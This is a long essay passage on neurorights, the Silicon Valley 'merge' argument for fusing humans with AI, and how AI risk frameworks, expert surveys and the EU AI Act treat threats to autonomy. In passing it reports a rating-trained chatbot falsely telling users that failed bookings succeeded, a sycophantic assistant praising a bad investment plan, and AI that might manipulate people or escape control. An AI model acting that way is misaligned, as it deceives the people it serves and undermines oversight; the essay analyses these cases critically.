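Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology*, propose four rights. Cognitive liberty is the right to use neurotechnology or refuse it. Mental privacy protects information about the brain, and mental integrity protects people from harmful interference with their brains. Psychological continuity protects a person's identity from changes she hasn't agreed to. Yuste and colleagues also call for protecting privacy, identity and agency. The case for such "neurorights" is that earlier lawmakers could usually assume a person's thoughts were out of reach unless she expressed them.

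Governments have begun to protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana followed in 2025. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

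The legal scholar Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance*, replies that human rights law already protects the mind, through rights such as freedom of thought, and that lawyers would do better to develop those rights than to add vague new ones. This is persuasive where an existing right plainly applies, as when a company secretly changes the settings of someone's implant. But courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought prohibits, and a specific law can set rules for headset makers before anyone sues.

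Other critics doubt that neural data deserve special treatment, because such data often reveal little more than other data do. Wexler and Thibault (2019), in *Mind-Reading or Misleading?*, questioned whether consumer EEG headsets could measure the mental states that their makers advertised. Better equipment can reveal more. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* describes an AI system that used signals recorded outside the head to guess accurately what people were typing on a keyboard. But keylogging software could have recorded the same text much more cheaply.

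California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from other sources. A headset's brain recording that reveals a user's depression counts as neural data, but the same conclusion drawn from the user's late-night scrolling doesn't, even though a company can use either to time its prompts in the same way. It would make more sense to protect sensitive conclusions about people however companies reach them. Brain recordings may still justify extra caution, because a person can keep a diary closed but can't use an implant-controlled arm without producing a recording, and future software may extract more from that recording than anyone can today.

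Privacy law also doesn't address most of the problems with control. A company could keep Paul's brain data secret and still sell him an arm that overrides his decisions. A right to mental integrity is more relevant, but the Dutch patient had agreed to his treatment, and the law couldn't give him a stimulation setting that preserved both his movement and his judgement. He was protected because his doctors could turn the stimulation down and asked him what he wanted when they did.

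## The argument for merging with AI and the objections to it

Paul has an implant because he cannot move his arms. Some technologists think that people like Helen, who can move hers, will eventually need implants too, because AI will otherwise leave them with no say in how the world is run. People in Silicon Valley call this prospect "the Merge". Vance describes it in *The Merge* as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. If its advocates are right, depending extremely closely on AI would protect people's autonomy.

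### Who wants people to merge

The idea of merging with machines is older than the devices now being developed to do it. In 1987 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that people would discard their bodies and transfer their minds to machines, as Wright (2026) recounts in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued that technology will soon free people from the limits of their biological brains. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale tiny particles, which a magnetic cap could control inside the brain. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, quotes him as saying, "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain." Subsense is still doing preclinical work, including experiments on mice.

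Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, is more concerned with danger. Mint's *From Musk to Meta* reports that he wants humans to keep pace with superintelligent AI systems that might one day go wrong. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a similar reason in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He thought it would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other. The merge could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot, he wrote.

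D. Scott Phoenix, an investor who founded the AI company Vicarious, told the TED conference in 2026 that the merger of humans and AI is about to begin. *Silicon Valley Wants to Put a Chip in Your Brain* (McHugh, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't think we are going to be able to control a God brain," but he thinks we could "humanize" it. Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock*, published in October 2026, calls for "alignment-by-integration", which means connecting human values and intentions directly to AI rather than trying to constrain it from outside. Pugnet believes people have only a short time to do this before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

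The companies that make the devices are vaguer about healthy users. Austin Chamber's company profile, *Neuralink*, promises to restore autonomy to patients and "unlock new dimensions of human potential". Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, has been more specific. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*, he expects an "otherwise healthy" person to receive an implant by 2030, although US regulators have so far allowed only investigational use in patients with severe neurological conditions. Merge Labs, a newer company that Altman backs, aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI has also invested in Merge Labs, and said in its announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), that brain-computer interfaces would give "anyone" a natural way to interact with AI.

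### The argument in steps

These advocates emphasise different things, but their case goes roughly like this:

1. AI will become far more capable than humans are without its help.
2. People who can't keep up with it will lose their influence, including influence over their own lives.
3. People who integrate closely with AI will be able to keep up.
4. Someone who merges with AI will still be the same person.
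5. She will also still govern herself.

Therefore, merging protects autonomy.

The claim that AI will far exceed human ability is a forecast, and the rest of the argument matters much less if the forecast is wrong. So it makes sense to assume here that it is right and examine what is supposed to follow.

Less capable people don't always lose their influence. A shareholder who can't read a balance sheet can still vote to dismiss the chief executive, and a client can sack a lawyer much cleverer than she is. But this works partly because the lawyer has a licence to lose and can't outwit every judge in the country. Laws and property rights might not restrain an AI that could outwit them all.

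Altman's point about conflict also assumes that AI will want to be dominant. Developers have some influence over what their systems pursue, so this is not a fact of nature like the rivalry between two species of squirrel. Hudson (2017) pointed out in *We're not in the merge* that Altman's plan assumes the machines will want to bring us with them, but machines that want this don't sound like the rivals he feared.

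People might also keep their influence without merging, for instance by building AI that reliably follows instructions or by limiting how powerful it becomes. Pugnet thinks that outside control can work for a few years but will eventually fail. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that the limits some people propose would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. That would seriously reduce people's autonomy, and any comparison with merging should take it into account. Still, a few years of successful control would give researchers time to find out whether merging works.

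### Keeping up at ten bits a second

Pugnet calls the growing mismatch between AI and human thought "the bandwidth problem". AI systems keep getting more capable, while we still direct them with keyboards, screens and clicks. If the keyboard is what slows us down, connecting our brains directly to computers should help.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a reason for doubt in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in very different activities,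 although the senses take in something like a billion bits a second. The bottleneck therefore seems to be inside the brain, and an implant that replaced Helen's keyboard would still be limited by how quickly she could think of something to type.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related doubt about sending information the other way, into the brain. Our eyes already deliver millions of bits a second to a part of the brain that is very good at making sense of them. Sending in more data wouldn't make people think faster unless the rest of the brain could use it. A computer also couldn't simply copy an idea into someone's head like a file, because each brain represents ideas in its own way. Bostrom concluded that people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, without surgery.

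A defender of merging could answer that 10 bits a second is plenty for someone in charge, because it lets them choose one of 1,024 (2^10) plans every second. If the AI prepares good plans, Helen can direct a great deal of work with very few signals. This is true, but she could send those signals with a mouse, without merging with the AI, and she would still have to understand the plans before choosing one.

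The time a human check takes matters when firms compete. Suppose Helen works for a company that uses AI to trade electricity. The AI completes each trade in 99 steps of 0.01 seconds, or 0.99 seconds in total, and Helen then spends 10 seconds checking it. Her check takes up 91% of the 10.99 seconds. A rival that removes the check can make about 11 trades in the time her company makes one.

An implant that saves Helen the one second she spent clicking cuts the trade to 9.99 seconds, and she still accounts for 90% of it. If the machine then becomes ten times as fast, her share rises to about 99%. The better the AI gets, the more the company gains by leaving her out, with or without an implant.

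Helen doesn't have to check every trade, just as managers don't read every email their staff send. If she spent 10 seconds reviewing the company's strategy after every 10,000 machine steps, her reviews would take up only about 9% of the time. Periodic review doesn't require an implant, and it is probably the best way for people to stay in charge of fast systems, as long as mistakes between reviews aren't disastrous. Another option that doesn't require an implant is for governments to make every company keep certain checks, so that no company gains by dropping them.

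Pugnet hopes that interfaces will eventually widen the bandwidth "of the mind itself", which would answer the objection but is far beyond anything that exists. Implants today mostly restore lost movement or speech. Mint quotes the ethicist Marcello Ienca on studies in which stimulation from outside the head slightly improved concentration and memory. The same column reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until such technology can augment their intelligence. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, suggested that Wang may be planning around capabilities that don't work the way he imagines.

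Pugnet also argues that AI could learn what people value from brain recordings rather than inferring it from their writing. Researchers could test this with a few hundred volunteers, without anyone else having to merge. But the recordings may not be a better guide. Brain activity includes passing impulses, like the annoyance of the man whose robotic arm crushed a cup, as well as the values that make people restrain them. What Helen writes after some thought may well reflect her values better than her brain's first reaction.

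### Replacing Helen cell by cell

To speed up the slow part, engineers would have to add to Helen's brain or replace some of it, and she might not survive the change. Advocates of merging often reply by describing a gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace one of her nerve cells with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the cell did. She notices nothing, and nobody would say she had died. The surgeons replace another cell, and continue for years until no nerve cells are left. No single replacement killed her, so it seems she has survived them all.

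This reasoning proves less than it seems to. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to turn it into something else, but removing enough grains leaves no heap.

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises further objections in *Artificial You* (2019). Many advocates think that a person is a pattern of information that could continue in a different material. But anyone with the right equipment could copy a pattern. If the surgeons made a second set of chips, two people could wake up with Helen's memories, each claiming to be her. Because they are two people, they can't both be Helen, and nothing in the pattern shows which of them she is. Schneider also warns that chips might not support consciousness. In that case, Helen's experience would disappear during the procedure while her body kept talking to the surgeons.

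David Chalmers, who helped to invent the example of Otto and his notebook, argues against this last possibility. Halfway through the procedure, Helen's experience would presumably be fading. She would see a tomato as washed-out pink while sincerely insisting that it was bright red, even though her reasoning was unimpaired. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, so he thinks her experience would probably continue. Others may find it easier to believe, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the matter, since Helen would say the same thing either way.

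Even if Chalmers is right and Helen also survives as the same person, the case offers little support for merging, because each chip does exactly what the old cell did and Helen thinks no faster than before. Merging is meant to change how a person thinks, so its advocates need to show that the person would survive that change as well as the change of material.

Supporters of merging have a good reply. A woman of sixty thinks very differently from the six-year-old she was, but we don't say that the girl died. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is not strict identity but a continuing chain of memories, intentions and character, which can be stronger or weaker. If Helen kept her memories and still cared about her friends, it would be odd for her to refuse a great improvement because philosophers couldn't agree on whether she would be numerically the same person.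 Altman also expects the merge to be gradual, which should make the chain easier to preserve.

Helen's autonomy depends more on what the added software does than on how much of her thinking it does. If it handles 99% of the calculation but works towards aims she already has, she resembles someone with an extremely powerful calculator. If it also supplies the aims, the result might be a different agent with Helen's childhood memories. That agent's approval of the aims would be weak evidence that they were Helen's own, just as Ruth's approval of her interest in money was weak evidence that the interest was hers.

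Some advocates of merging seem content for us to leave descendants rather than survive ourselves. Moravec thought we could take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants. Benson, in *Reporting back from TED 2026*, quotes Phoenix as saying, "Mergers that succeed leave descendants. Mergers that fail leave fossils." But a mother who is proud of her children doesn't govern herself through them. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Those bacteria have left an enormous number of descendants, none of which can live outside a cell. That merger succeeded by Phoenix's standard, but it is not a good model of self-rule.

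### When colleagues get implants first

Phoenix doesn't expect everyone to be enthusiastic. He told his audience that "someone you work with will get it first" and that they themselves would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones, and then give in. His prediction also describes how people can end up with something they never wanted.

Suppose Helen and her colleague Omar compete for bonuses. An implant costs each of them the equivalent of £2,000 in money, pain and risk. If only one of them has an implant, that person takes £5,000 in bonuses from the other. The table shows how Helen does in each case, compared with neither of them having one.

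| | Omar has no implant | Omar has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Helen has no implant | £0 | −£5,000 |
| Helen has an implant | +£3,000 | −£2,000 |

Helen is £3,000 better off with an implant, whatever Omar does. The same is true of Omar, so they both get one, and each ends up £2,000 worse off than if neither had. Nobody deceived or forced them, and they both chose sensibly. So a company can't cite the number of people who choose implants as proof that implants benefit them.

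Helen could lose much more than a bonus by refusing the implant. If her employer makes it a condition of keeping her job, and she can't find other work that would support her, she has only one acceptable option, which is coercion under the definition that Carroll and colleagues borrow from Wood. If no employer requires it but customers gradually stop hiring anyone without one, it is harder to name a person who coerces her. But her options are just as poor, so she still lacks the real options that agency requires.

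The example assumes that implants only move money between people. They might also make work more productive and everyone richer. Defenders of merging can point to literacy, which is close to compulsory in most countries. An adult who can't read has great trouble finding a job, but we don't conclude that schools have coerced the rest of us. Reading makes people more autonomous, even if they had little choice about learning it.

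This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that social pressure alone makes a technology objectionable. But learning to read doesn't require brain surgery, and no company can withdraw the ability or change it overnight. These differences also matter for Wang's future children. Parents also choose a school without their child's consent, but as an adult she can reject what it taught her without an operation.

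Governments could forbid employers to require implants through ordinary employment law, without mass surveillance. Milder pressure might be harder to prevent. TED's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024) opens with an imagined office in 2035, where employees wear company-issued earbuds that record their brain activity and stress. An employee could have a legal right not to wear the earbuds and still worry about what her manager would think. A ban on requiring implants also wouldn't help the self-employed or stop competition from countries without such a ban.

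### Who can update the device or switch it off

Altman believed in 2017 that the merge had already begun. As evidence, he wrote that "our phones control us", that social media feeds determine how we feel, and that search engines decide what we think. He also found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do. He may have been exaggerating, but his examples are of people losing control, and they suggest that close integration with a system can reduce a person's autonomy.

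Anyone considering merging with an AI would want to know who can change its software, read their data or turn it off, and what happens if the maker goes bankrupt. Vance points out that Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, knew his would be the worst the company ever made, because every later one should be better. Accepting it was reasonable for a man who couldn't use his hands. But a healthy person who merged early would depend on the maker for every improvement, and the longer they relied on the implant, the harder it would be to refuse a higher price or new terms.

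She would also have to trust whoever runs the company later. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* (2026) lists accusations that Neuralink has skirted regulations, misled investors and put speed before safety. The article is openly hostile and its accusations aren't findings, but the maker's record matters more for an implant than for a phone, which people can leave at home. Mint is especially worried about implants from companies that depend on advertising revenue. Schneider, who is sympathetic to improving people with technology, told McHugh that platforms would ruin that prospect if they used data about people's thoughts to manipulate them.

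Better design would answer much of this objection. The software could run on a computer that Helen owns, install updates only when she agrees, and keep working if the company closes. She could also have a physical switch to turn the device off. Regulators could require all of this before allowing anyone to sell implants to healthy people. But as with her email assistant, the switch would protect her only as long as she could manage without the device.

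Good design helps less if the AI itself is the problem. Phoenix thinks that people won't be able to control a vastly more powerful AI but could humanize it by merging with it. It is unclear why an AI that people can't control from outside would become safer once connected to their brains. Influence could run in both directions, and the AI would be faster and more capable than the person. Pugnet's title raises the same worry, since one of the meanings he gives for "phase lock" is a circuit anchoring itself to a master reference, and Helen seems unlikely to be the master.

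Merging would be safe only with an AI that people already had good reason to trust. But they could ask such an AI for help without merging with it, so they would have much less reason to merge. A defender of merging can reply that trust comes in degrees, and that an AI might be safe enough for a limited connection without being safe enough to run the world by itself. That may be true, and it would justify connecting gradually and with ways to back out, but not rushing to connect on the grounds that the AI is about to become uncontrollable.

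Even an AI that served Helen perfectly wouldn't protect her from other AIs. Some companies and governments would presumably keep using unmerged AI, which would have no human in it to slow it down. The trading example suggests that it would often outcompete her. Merging would remove the danger Altman described only if nearly every powerful AI were merged with people and someone enforced this. Advocates who think governments can't control AI from outside need to explain how governments could enforce such a requirement.

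### What staying separate might cost

Defenders can accept many of these objections and still say that Helen would be worse off without the implant. If AI systems come to decide who gets a loan, what the news covers and which laws pass, keeping her brain as it is won't be enough to preserve her present autonomy. Hyperdimensional says it is hard to imagine how humans will keep a collective grasp on the world without new technology, including a faster fusion of people and machines. Helen might govern her life better if she merged and had some influence than if she stayed unmerged and had none. Paul already gives up a little control to his robotic arm and gains a great deal.

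Whether the argument for merging works depends on how bad staying separate would be and how likely merging is to succeed. Suppose, very crudely, that Helen would keep 30% of her present control over her life if she stayed separate, 80% if she merged and it went well, and none if she merged and it went badly. Merging would then be the better bet only if its chance of going well were above 37.5%, because 0.375 × 80% is 30%. If she would keep 60% by staying separate, the chance would have to be above 75%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and control over a life can't really be measured as a percentage. But people who expect separation to be a catastrophe can reasonably accept much worse odds than people who expect it to be only a disadvantage.

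What people lose by staying separate also depends partly on how many others merge. Joe Allen, a conservative critic quoted by McHugh, complains that technologists have told a generation to look forward to being pets "to the machines or to billionaires with machines". If only rich people can afford good implants, Helen may lose her influence to them before she loses any to AI. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) lists inequality among the problems with implants for enhancement. Advocates who warn people about being left behind should therefore also consider those who couldn't afford to merge.

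Helen can also wait and merge later, whereas she may not be able to undo a merge that has changed her brain and her aims. Waiting would be a mistake if Pugnet is right that the opportunity will soon close for good, but he would need good evidence of that to justify an irreversible step, especially when no implant yet lets a healthy person keep up with AI. In the meantime, she can use an AI assistant on a screen, which gives her much of the help that advocates hope to get from an implant and which she can stop using.

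## How these risks differ from misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Governments and AI companies usually sort AI risks by cause, because different causes need different remedies, such as arresting a fraudster or repairing a faulty sensor. This approach is harder to apply to Ruth, Helen, Otto and Paul, because much of what could go wrong for them involves neither a criminal nor a fault.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

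The simplest division of AI risks is between misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and accidents, in which an AI system causes harm that nobody wanted. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm and away from the conditions that made that step likely. They proposed adding structural risk, which covers how AI changes the situation in which people act, and how that situation, including competition between firms or states, affects how they build and use AI.

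In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. Someone investigating this as an accident would ask why the car didn't brake, but to look for structural causes they would also ask whether the race to build self-driving cars encouraged companies to take such chances.

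A robotic arm with a loose wire malfunctions because it fails to do what its developer or user intended. Misalignment, a mismatch between a system's goals and the intended ones, can cause accidents even when every part works. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, for example, a chatbot told users that their failed bookings had succeeded. Its training had rewarded good ratings, so it pursued them, whereas a travel company would want honest answers.

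Many recent reports use the term "systemic risk" rather than "structural risk", though the two ideas overlap heavily. Systemic risk is harm that arises from widespread use and incentives, without any single bad actor or faulty system to blame.

### Five cases

Otto gets a phone call from a chatbot that imitates his nephew's voice and asks for money. Omar talks every night to a companion app that its maker has tuned to keep people talking as long as possible. Ruth asks an AI assistant whether to put her savings into a business, and it calls her bad plan brilliant because it was trained on users' ratings. A doctor who has used AI in colonoscopies for years now finds fewer growths when working without it.

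The maker of Paul's implant sends out an update. Until now, his signal has had a weight of 0.6 in controlling the robotic arm and the software's prediction a weight of 0.4, so the arm followed his signal when the two disagreed. The update swaps the weights. If his signal points to the water and the software predicts that he wants coffee, the arm now brings him coffee.

The maker has a decent reason for this, because the software's guess is right more often than Paul's decoded signal, so he will get the wrong drink less often. But nobody asked Paul whether he wanted this.

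| Case | Does anyone intend harm? | Does the system do what its maker built it to do? | Did the person agree? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot scam | Yes | Yes, unless the scammer got round a chatbot's safeguards | No | Catching scammers and blocking this use |
| Companion app tuned for engagement | No, but the maker may not care | Yes | To the app, but probably not to the tuning | A different objective, and limits on the design |
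| Sycophantic assistant | No | Not if the maker wanted honest answers | To advice, but not to flattery | Different training, and tests before release |
| Doctor who has lost a skill | No | Yes | Perhaps, or the hospital decided | Regular practice without the AI |
| Implant with changed settings | No | Yes | To the implant, but not to the change | Asking first, and letting the user change it back |

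The scam is plainly misuse. Otto loses money because someone set out to take it, and the AI made this easier.

The sycophantic assistant is misaligned only if its maker wanted something better than users' approval. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, which suggests that it wanted something better. But if a company is content with flattery because flattered users keep paying, the assistant is doing what the company wants. Ruth gets the same bad advice in both cases, but in the second the company would see nothing to correct.

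Omar's companion app is in that position from the start. Structural risk fits his case better than misuse, especially if he would switch to a rival app as soon as his own became less absorbing. The company deliberately uses software on him, but it wants his time, and any damage to his friendships is a side effect that it neither seeks nor prevents. If that were enough for misuse, almost every harmful product would count. Still, a company without any rivals would also earn more by keeping him talking, so reducing competition might not help him.

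The doctor's case fits structural risk well when many doctors are in her position. Each hospital saves time by letting the AI help with every examination, and has little reason to pay for unaided practice that would mainly matter if the AI failed. A whole profession could lose a skill this way without anyone choosing that outcome. If only one doctor is affected and she knew what she was giving up, it may be better to call it her own decision than a risk from AI. (The evidence that doctors lose much skill this way is still weak.)

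Paul's case fits the division into misuse, accident and structure worst. If a hacker had changed the weights, it would be misuse, and if a bug had changed them, it would be a malfunction. But a well-meaning company changed them on purpose, and the arm works better than before, at least by the company's measure. The harm doesn't depend on widespread use either, since it would be just as bad if Paul were the only person with the implant. Paul was wronged because he agreed to one arrangement and got another. The division misses this because it doesn't take consent into account.

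### Where published schemes put manipulation and autonomy

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes manipulation as malicious use and risks to human autonomy as systemic, but acknowledges that AI systems can also manipulate people without anyone intending it.

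This works for Otto's scam and for the doctor, but it is awkward for Omar. The techniques that keep him talking fall under malicious use, although nobody is malicious, and his growing dependence falls under systemic risks. A reader who wants to know how the app's design leads to his dependence would have to combine the two discussions.

The MIT AI Risk Repository divides risks more finely, sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 subdomains. It separately classifies them by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. Researchers can therefore record that a risk concerns autonomy without first deciding whether anyone intended the harm.

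The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes a subdomain called "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, and AI systems whose decisions reduce human control. Possible results include feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The doctor's case fits this subdomain, and Paul's roughly does too, although the maker, rather than an AI system, decided to reduce his control.

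But this isn't the only subdomain that concerns people's autonomy. Seven of the 24 definitions mention either autonomy or the manipulation of people.

| Subdomain | What the definition includes | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Delegated decisions and reduced control | Human-computer interaction |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Dependence that can compromise autonomy | Human-computer interaction |
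| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Manipulating people for personal advantage | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Manipulating politics, opinion and behaviour | Malicious actors and misuse |
| False or misleading information | False beliefs that undermine autonomy | Misinformation |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Manipulation as a means to those goals | AI system safety |
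| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Persuasion and manipulation that could cause mass harm | AI system safety |

Some of this separation makes sense, since a scammer and an over-trusting user need different responses. But one harm can have several causes, so it can end up in different categories depending on which cause someone has in mind. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected comments from experts who used the repository's categories. One comment cited suicides linked to chatbots under loss of human agency, because people had come to rely on AI for emotional support. Another cited a chatbot-related suicide under competition between developers, because competition pushes them to keep users engaged.

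### How 272 experts rated the loss of autonomy

These comments came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

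The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are, and in the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. If nothing changed, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, the average was still at least 5% for every risk, but it stayed above 10% for only five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

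Loss of human agency and autonomy wasn't one of those five, so the experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% even after pragmatic efforts. It was also outside the top five for average severity if nothing changed, and for how often experts named it as a top concern. A shortage of specialists doesn't explain these results, because 127 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in the subject, making it the joint third most common area.

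The estimated 5% to 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years is startlingly high, and there are reasons not to take it at face value. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. They note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about those risks.

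But the severity scale may also have made the loss of autonomy look less serious than experts thought. It covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, the environment, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, but not autonomy. Suppose an expert had to rate what happened to Ruth when a video app changed her values over a year. She wasn't injured, didn't lose money and can still vote. The change would count as negligible in almost every area, even if it happened to millions of people.

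Experts who considered the loss of autonomy serious therefore had to express this through another harm on the scale. One wrote that uses of AI that erode agency had already caused losses of more than $10,000 by 2025. Another pointed to a possible rise in suicides. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that security disasters may be easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social change. The five-year limit adds to the problem because a slow shift in what people value might barely have begun by 2030.

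The ranking of overreliance, the risk that people trust or depend on AI too much, depended on what experts were asked. It ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three top concerns, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The gap may also exist because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but could choose any risk as a top concern, including one outside their field that came to mind easily.

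Some comments about autonomy were more pessimistic than its overall ranking. One expert expected it to be "highly neglected", although the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within the next five years. The expert worried that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Helen has the same problem on a small scale. She could cancel her email assistant at any time, but she won't because she has arranged her life around it.

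The experts disagreed about who should prevent the loss of autonomy. One thought users were primarily responsible and should learn to think critically before delegating a decision. Another thought the developers of general-purpose AI were primarily responsible, because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep. For most of the 24 risks, the panel gave developers and governments the most responsibility and considered users and the public the most vulnerable.

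Critical thinking would help the doctor, who can ask for practice sessions, and it might help Ruth question advice that seems too good to be true. It would do much less about the slow change in her values, because she never saw it as a decision. It would not help Paul, who had no part in deciding the weights.

### What large companies acknowledge

The same research team then examined whether large companies publicly acknowledge these risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The team collected 539 documents, mostly in January and February 2026, used a language model to find passages that mentioned one of the 24 risks, and had people check the results.

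| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it | Estimated share of the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 3.9% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the loss of human agency, all in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and search. None of the 100 randomly selected companies did. The estimate of 0.4% for the largest 1,000 is therefore based entirely on those four companies, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 3.1%.

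Even in sectors that the Delphi experts considered extremely vulnerable to loss of agency, only 10% of the largest companies mentioned it. The experts also rated companies that build AI into their products or operations as highly responsible for addressing it, with an average score of 4.2 out of 5. Of the 100 largest companies, 96 use AI in this way, and 4% of those acknowledged the risk.

The researchers suggest that companies mainly report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that harm the public. The figures fit this explanation, since fraud and cyberattacks cost companies money, while a company may well profit when customers gradually hand over their decisions to its software. But a low figure doesn't always mean that companies are neglecting a risk, because some, such as cement manufacturers, have no particular reason to discuss their customers' autonomy.

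The study measured only what companies acknowledged, which may differ from what they do to protect users, so it can't show how well they handle the risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one step to reduce AI risks, but they rarely linked these steps to particular risks. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they weren't publicly listed, although their assistants are among the most likely to affect how people think and decide.

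### What the EU's ban on manipulative AI covers

Whether a harm counts as misuse matters most when it determines what the law allows. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
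- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

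The words "or the effect" extend the ban beyond misuse. A company can break it without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour, and according to the Act's introductory text, nobody needs to have intended the significant harm. The ban can apply even if a system's provider never wanted it to manipulate anyone, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intention. The European Commission addressed this in non-binding guidelines published in February 2025, explaining that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly during training.

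One of the guidelines' examples closely resembles Helen's health app. A well-being chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, the chatbot is illegal even though the provider didn't intend the harm.

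The harm threshold limits the ban much more than the question of intention does. Under the guidelines, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They can also consider the combined effect of small harms over time, which matters for a system that influences someone a little every day.

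Otto's scam is clearly covered, and the guidelines give a very similar example, a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. Omar's companion app could be covered if its techniques were manipulative and made him seriously ill or isolated, but not just because he spends more time on it than he would like. If Ruth lost her savings on the assistant's advice, the loss might well be significant, but a regulator would have to show that flattery had appreciably impaired her ability to decide and that she wouldn't have invested anyway.

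The Act's ban on manipulation doesn't cover the doctor, because nobody used a manipulative technique on her. It probably doesn't cover Paul either. The Act's introductory text names brain-machine interfaces as a technology that could make manipulation easier, but the ban concerns people's decisions, and the update changed only what the arm did with Paul's decision. Medical-device regulators are better placed to protect him, since they often review updates that could affect a device's safety or performance. But a regulator that counted only wrong drinks would probably approve this update.

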